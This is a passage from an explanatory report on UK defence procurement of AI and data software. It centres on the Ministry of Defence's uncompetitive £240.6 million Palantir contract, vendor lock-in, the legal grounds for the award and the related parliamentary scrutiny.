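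Arondite already sells Cobalt, a platform for coordinating missions. The Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade use it, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). The new project, Sovereign Harness, is meant to let the forces change the AI models that work with Cobalt without replacing the underlying systems.

If the Army's vehicle-recognition model failed in snow and a rival's model did better, engineers might normally have to rebuild the connections to the cameras, maps and screens to switch models. With a common layer between the models and everything else, the rival would need to connect only to that layer. The Army would still have to test the new model before using it, and the rival would still need a contract, but changing supplier should take less engineering work.

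This is the most direct attempt so far to deal with vendor lock-in, but it could shift the lock-in from models to Arondite's layer. Companies in the scheme keep the intellectual property they create, so if several units come to rely on the layer, the ministry could find Arondite hard to replace even if models are easy to replace. The risk depends largely on whether the layer uses open standards that another company could implement.

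### Small firms and signed contracts

The sums behind these routes look very different once budgets are separated from contracts and working systems.

| Route | Money announced | Known contracts or awards | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Defence Innovation | £400 million a year | Part-funding for Proteus, among others | Proteus has flown as a demonstrator |
| Commercial X awards to new suppliers | Up to £100 million over four years | Several, the largest worth £4 million | Not stated |
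| Defence Tech Scaler | Up to £50 million | Four enterprise agreements | Not stated |
| ASGARD framework | Ceiling of £180 million over four years | Rowden, £4.268 million | Not stated |
| Taskforce RAID | £100 million over four years | Partners named, but no contract values | Not stated |
| Sovereign AI scheme | £180 million across government | Arondite, £3.1 million | Cobalt is; the new layer is in development |

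Some contracts may be secret or missing from public notices, and several of these routes are less than a year old. Even so, the table helps explain why founders and ministers describe the same reforms so differently.

The ministry opened a Defence Office for Small Business Growth in January 2026 and plans to spend an extra £2.5 billion with small and medium-sized firms by May 2028, a 50 per cent rise in direct spending. The extra spending covers every kind of supplier, not just AI companies. In March 2026, Pollard said that three-month contracts would bring defence closer to investors' timelines, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026).

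Founders want orders, and Craig Beddis, chief executive of the simulation company Hadean, called reliance on free trials "completely unsustainable" in *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?* (Coulter, 2026). Andy Bloxham of the investment firm Foresight Group said promising companies would run out of money or look elsewhere if contracts took years. Bloxham thought Taskforce RAID was a credible attempt to move faster, but that it had been added to a system never designed for that speed.

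Both men would gain from quicker and larger orders, and neither gave figures for how long contracts now take. But Hadean is one of the four companies with an enterprise agreement, so Beddis was criticising a system that already includes his company. He objected that the ministry could not match the people who needed a product with the money to pay for it. A faster contract does not solve that if no unit has a budget to place an order. Hadean has meanwhile sold to the US Department of War, and Beddis said startups like his had to "follow the money to grow".

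## Why did Palantir get a £240 million contract without competition?

Palantir has a three-year contract worth £240.6 million, about 56 times the only recorded order under the ASGARD framework, while Hadean and other small firms look for military units with money to spend. The ministry held no competition because its data systems already ran on Palantir's software, and it judged that changing supplier would cost too much and disrupt military operations. The Procurement Act allows direct awards for such reasons. But the ministry had also bought the earlier software without competition, and critics argue that it should have prepared for a switch to another supplier.

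Palantir's software links data that an organisation keeps in separate systems. A helicopter's repair history might be in one database, its location in another and its crew's training records in a third. The software lets staff see all these records together, and teams can build planning tools that use the links. If the ministry changed supplier, it could take its data, but the ministry or its new supplier would have to rebuild many of the links and tools.

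### Three agreements

| Agreement | Date | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First enterprise agreement | 2022 | £75.2 million over three years | Contract, no competition |
| Strategic partnership | 18 September 2025 | Up to £1.5 billion of investment by Palantir, and defence "opportunities" of up to £750 million over five years | Not binding |
| New enterprise agreement | Signed 30 December 2025 | £240.6 million, April 2026 to March 2029 | Contract, no competition |

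*Revealed* (Colbert, 2026), an article for the news site the Nerve, reports that the ministry has dealt with Palantir since at least 2015 and spent over £53.1 million with it between 2015-16 and 2020-21. At least one early purchase went through the Crown Commercial Service (CCS). In March 2022 the Navy gave Palantir a one-year, £10 million contract under the CCS's G-Cloud 12 framework (Contracts Finder, 2022).

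The first enterprise agreement made Palantir a supplier to the whole ministry. ITPro's *MoD targets 'integrated' data-driven armed forces with £75m Palantir deal* describes the agreement as support for the ministry's digital transformation. Any part of UK defence could use the software, at several levels of classification, according to a Palantir press release that the former government procurement lawyer David Allen Green (2026) quotes in *Land and Expand*.

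The September 2025 partnership was a statement of intentions. Palantir would make London its European defence headquarters, create up to 350 jobs and mentor small British firms, according to the government's announcement, *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. The two sides would also develop AI for intelligence, planning and targeting. The £750 million was the possible value of future work with UK defence. The defence minister Luke Pollard confirmed in a written answer for the Ministry of Defence (2026) that the partnership was not a contract and did not commit the ministry to any spending.

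Pollard has described the link between the partnership and the new contract in two ways. On 10 February 2026 he told the Commons that the ministry had negotiated the partnership "as part of the development of the new enterprise agreement", and counted the £1.5 billion among the benefits of the contract. On 27 February he wrote that officials had negotiated the contract after the partnership, through separate processes. The difference matters because, as Green argues, a promise to invest elsewhere should not be a reason to award a contract.

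### More software or a higher price?

The first agreement cost about £25 million a year and the new one will cost £80.2 million a year, more than three times as much. The ministry has not published the number of users, the price of a licence or a list of the programmes each agreement covers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise comes from extra software rather than higher prices.

There are some signs that the scope grew. In its notices, the ministry called the new contract a "follow on" for "continued" licences and support, but it also mentioned live operations and links with allies' Palantir systems. Pollard told MPs that, besides what Palantir already provided, the agreement included areas where the ministry had a "robust technical justification" for choosing the company.

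The £25 million a year also leaves out a lot of earlier spending. Colbert puts the ministry's total spending on Palantir at £196 million from April 2021 to 2026, or roughly £39 million a year. If the new agreement absorbs work that the ministry used to buy separately, the real increase could be closer to double than triple. According to Lucas Amin's *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (2026), an article for the newsletter Democracy for Sale, the Financial Times reported in autumn 2026 that the ministry had spent a further £186 million on Palantir over the past decade that its published contracts did not account for. Adding that sum to Colbert's figures would probably count some spending twice.

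The money comes from the ministry's existing budgets for the three financial years. In another written answer, the Ministry of Defence's *Palantir* (2026), Pollard said that the contract needed no separate Treasury approval. Healey, as Defence Secretary, decided to award it.

### The legal case

The Ministry of Defence relied on section 41 of the Procurement Act and two of the grounds for direct award in its Schedule 5, according to *UK5* (2025), the contract's transparency notice. Paragraph 6 applies when, for technical reasons, only one supplier can do the work. Paragraph 7 covers extending or partly replacing an existing supplier's work when changing supplier would be too difficult technically.

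The ministry justified awarding the contract without competition by saying that only Palantir could license and fully support the architecture its analytics used. It said that changing supplier would mean rebuilding that architecture, getting the replacement accredited at the required security levels and retraining staff. The change would also disrupt operations already under way, and the ministry would temporarily lose some capability, including its ability to work with allies' systems.

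These facts fit paragraph 7 fairly well. A new platform would almost certainly be incompatible with tools that staff had built on the old one, and a failed migration could leave commanders without a system that Pollard says the ministry uses every day. However, the ministry gave no figure for the cost of switching, so outsiders cannot compare it with the £165 million increase over the old contract.

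Whether paragraph 6 applies depends on how the ministry defines its need. Only Palantir can meet a need to keep its own platform running, but other companies might offer commanders a way to combine and analyse data. Green points out that the ministry has published no specification, so outsiders cannot judge whether a rival could have met its requirements.

The contract's growth makes the ministry's argument harder to defend. If the scope stayed the same, the price has roughly trebled. If the scope grew, the case for skipping a competition is weaker for the new parts, because there is nothing to rebuild where staff do not yet use Palantir. The ministry could answer that new tools have to work with the old ones, and paragraph 7 does allow extensions and sets no limit on value.

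In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence published a notice that it had signed the contract. The notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), gave a different legal ground but also referred readers back to the transparency notice. The new ground is for defence contracts that a buyer could instead have made by changing an existing contract. It allows only changes that are not substantial, or certain others that raise the value by no more than 50 per cent. The Palantir contract is worth about 220 per cent more than its predecessor. In a written answer of 17 February for the Ministry of Defence (2026), Pollard cited only paragraphs 6 and 7, so the January entry may have been a mistake on the form.

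Rivals had little time to object. The ministry published the transparency notice at 1:39pm on 17 December 2025 and the formal award notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (Ministry of Defence, 2025), 14 minutes later. The award notice began a standstill of eight working days, which ran over Christmas. A buyer may not enter into the contract until the standstill ends. The Cabinet Office (2026) data record gives the end as 11:59:59pm on 30 December, but the ministry signed on that date. It may have complied if the contract became binding only after the standstill, but the published dates do not show whether that happened.

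### Did the ministry create its own lock-in?

Green thinks the ministry's difficulty in 2025 was foreseeable in 2022. In the press release for the first agreement, Palantir described a transformation that would last until 2030, but the contract was for only three years. The ministry was therefore about to build important work on one company's software and would need a new contract halfway through. A buyer in that position normally agrees an exit plan, which sets out how the supplier will help hand over the work and what rights the buyer keeps during the handover.

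The 2022 contract had a schedule titled "Exit Management Plan", but the ministry did not publish the schedules. Green infers that any plan was not good enough to allow a competition in 2025. The ministry might have had a workable plan and decided not to use it, but that would be hard to reconcile with what it wrote about the difficulty of switching.

Green directs the criticism at the ministry. In Green's view, Palantir did what any rational company would do and appears to have acted lawfully. The problem is not limited to Palantir. In RUSI's *Times Radio* (2026), a commentator from the defence think tank said departments had often created dependencies that forced them to renew contracts.

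The charge that the ministry helped to create its own dependence on Palantir is stronger as a criticism of how it managed the first contract than as a legal objection to the second. Under the 2015 regulations, which Green assumes governed the first contract, a buyer could not use the single-supplier exception if it had artificially narrowed its requirement. Paragraphs 6 and 7 of the new Act contain no such condition, although the Act does have a similar limit for urgent purchases, where a buyer cannot rely on an emergency of its own making.

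By December 2025 the ministry probably had no practical way to replace Palantir before April 2026. It could still have considered a shorter contract to keep the software running while it tested the market. The transparency notice does not compare the contract with that option. The ministry has published four specific performance indicators, which cover availability, technical support, programme requirements and social value. None measures how easily the ministry could leave Palantir.

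### Mandelson, data and the exit question

The Commons discussed the contract on 10 February 2026, in an urgent question recorded in Hansard's *Ministry of Defence* (2026). James Cartlidge, the shadow defence secretary, asked about Peter Mandelson, whom the government had sacked as ambassador to Washington. Palantir had been a client of the lobbying firm Global Counsel, and Cartlidge said Mandelson was a controlling shareholder in the firm at the time. In February 2025 Mandelson had attended a meeting in Washington between Palantir and Keir Starmer, then prime minister.

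Pollard replied that Mandelson had "no influence" on the award and that the decision was Healey's alone. Several MPs asked whether anybody had taken minutes in Washington. Pollard left that question for Downing Street to answer and said the government would publish relevant papers. The Conservative MP Julian Smith objected that the run-up to the decision was more of a concern than the decision itself. Nobody in the debate produced evidence that Mandelson had affected the contract, but Pollard could do little to dispel the suspicion without a record of the meeting.

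MPs also raised the movement of staff from the ministry to Palantir. Barnaby Kistruck, the ministry's industrial strategy director, left in August 2025 and joined the company nine days later. openDemocracy (2026) understood that Kistruck had played a key role in writing the Strategic Defence Review, which recommended a bigger role for AI, but it did not suggest any wrongdoing. According to DIGIT, the ministry barred Kistruck from advising on government contract bids for 12 months after leaving. Pollard wrote on 17 February that no ministers or former officials with prior links to Palantir had taken part in the procurement. The ministry has not published its conflicts assessment for the contract, and the law does not require it to.

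The Liberal Democrat Calum Miller asked for a guarantee that no data would go beyond the ministry. Pollard said that the data stayed in the UK under the ministry's control, and that Palantir could change nothing without the ministry's consent. In a written answer about access by foreign governments, reported by the UK Defence Journal, he added that the ministry owned all data it used or developed in the software. These protections are useful, but they don't ensure that the ministry could leave Palantir, because it could own every record about its helicopters and still need the company to run the tools that make sense of them.

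Two MPs asked about an exit strategy. Pollard told Labour's Lauren Sullivan that the ministry took vendor lock-in "very seriously", then returned to the controls on data. When the Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley repeated the question, Pollard said that the ministry kept all contracts under review and wanted more British AI companies to work in defence. Pollard gave neither MP a plan for leaving Palantir. John Glen, a Conservative, said that real competition in future would take more than a strategy for small firms.

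Colbert reported in October, citing the Financial Times, that the government has since begun to look for British alternatives to Palantir, including companies that could take over its NHS data platform. The Arondite defence project might eventually make AI models easier to swap, but it is not a replacement for Palantir's platform.

### Palantir and the rules for buying software

While Palantir was negotiating its new contract, it was advising the ministry on how to buy software. In September 2025 the ministry asked Palantir and five other members of the Defence Industrial Joint Council, a forum for officials and major suppliers, how it could buy software faster. Amin and Geoghegan (2026) reported this in *Revealed*, using documents that Democracy for Sale obtained under freedom of information law.

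Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in the UK, presented the results to Pollard and senior procurement officials in February 2026. The 23-page report, "The Need for Speed", made 35 recommendations. It called for less paperwork, lighter scrutiny of investments and more power for junior officials to approve deals. It also proposed that the ministry "should be able to scale proven contracts without new competitions".

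The ministry rejected only one recommendation outright. By 14 May the head of its commercial function reported "significant progress", with many of the others already delivered. According to the minutes, Mosley welcomed how the ministry had received the work.

Some of this advice could help any supplier. Long approvals hurt small firms most, and slow buying was a problem before Palantir described it. But a rule that makes it easier to expand existing contracts mainly helps companies that already have them, and few software suppliers have one as large as Palantir's. Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption agreed that defence buying needed to be faster, but said the ministry should have consulted independent experts. She called for the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, to review whether the ministry was following its conflict-of-interest rules.

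The review is unlikely to have affected the £240.6 million award, because Mosley presented it more than a month after the ministry signed the contract. It could matter more for later decisions. The ministry can simplify its own approvals, but the Procurement Act still limits how far it can enlarge a contract without competition.

### The missing contract

Under section 53 of the Procurement Act 2023, a public body that signs a contract worth more than £5 million must normally publish a copy within 90 days. For the Palantir contract, that period ended on 29 March 2026. Under the government's *Guidance*, buyers should attach the contract to the notice that announces it, but they may remove passages that the Act exempts.

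In its January notice, the ministry wrote that a redacted copy of the contract "can be made available upon request" after 90 days, "in line with the Procurement Act 2023". The Act has no such arrangement. When Amin asked about the contract in November, an official said the ministry had not held it back for any particular reason and called the failure to publish it an "admin error". On 6 November the ministry promised to publish a redacted copy "imminently", but it had still not appeared on 12 November, the date of the latest public report.

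Late publication is common. Transparency International found in October 2026 that three in ten contracts under the new Act were still unpublished, according to Amin. But probably few drew as much attention from MPs as this one, and the ministry had eight months after the Commons debate to notice the mistake.

A published copy of the contract might explain the price rise and show how the data controls work, but it might not show whether the ministry has a way to leave in 2029. When the ministry published the 2022 contract, it left out all the schedules, including the exit plan.
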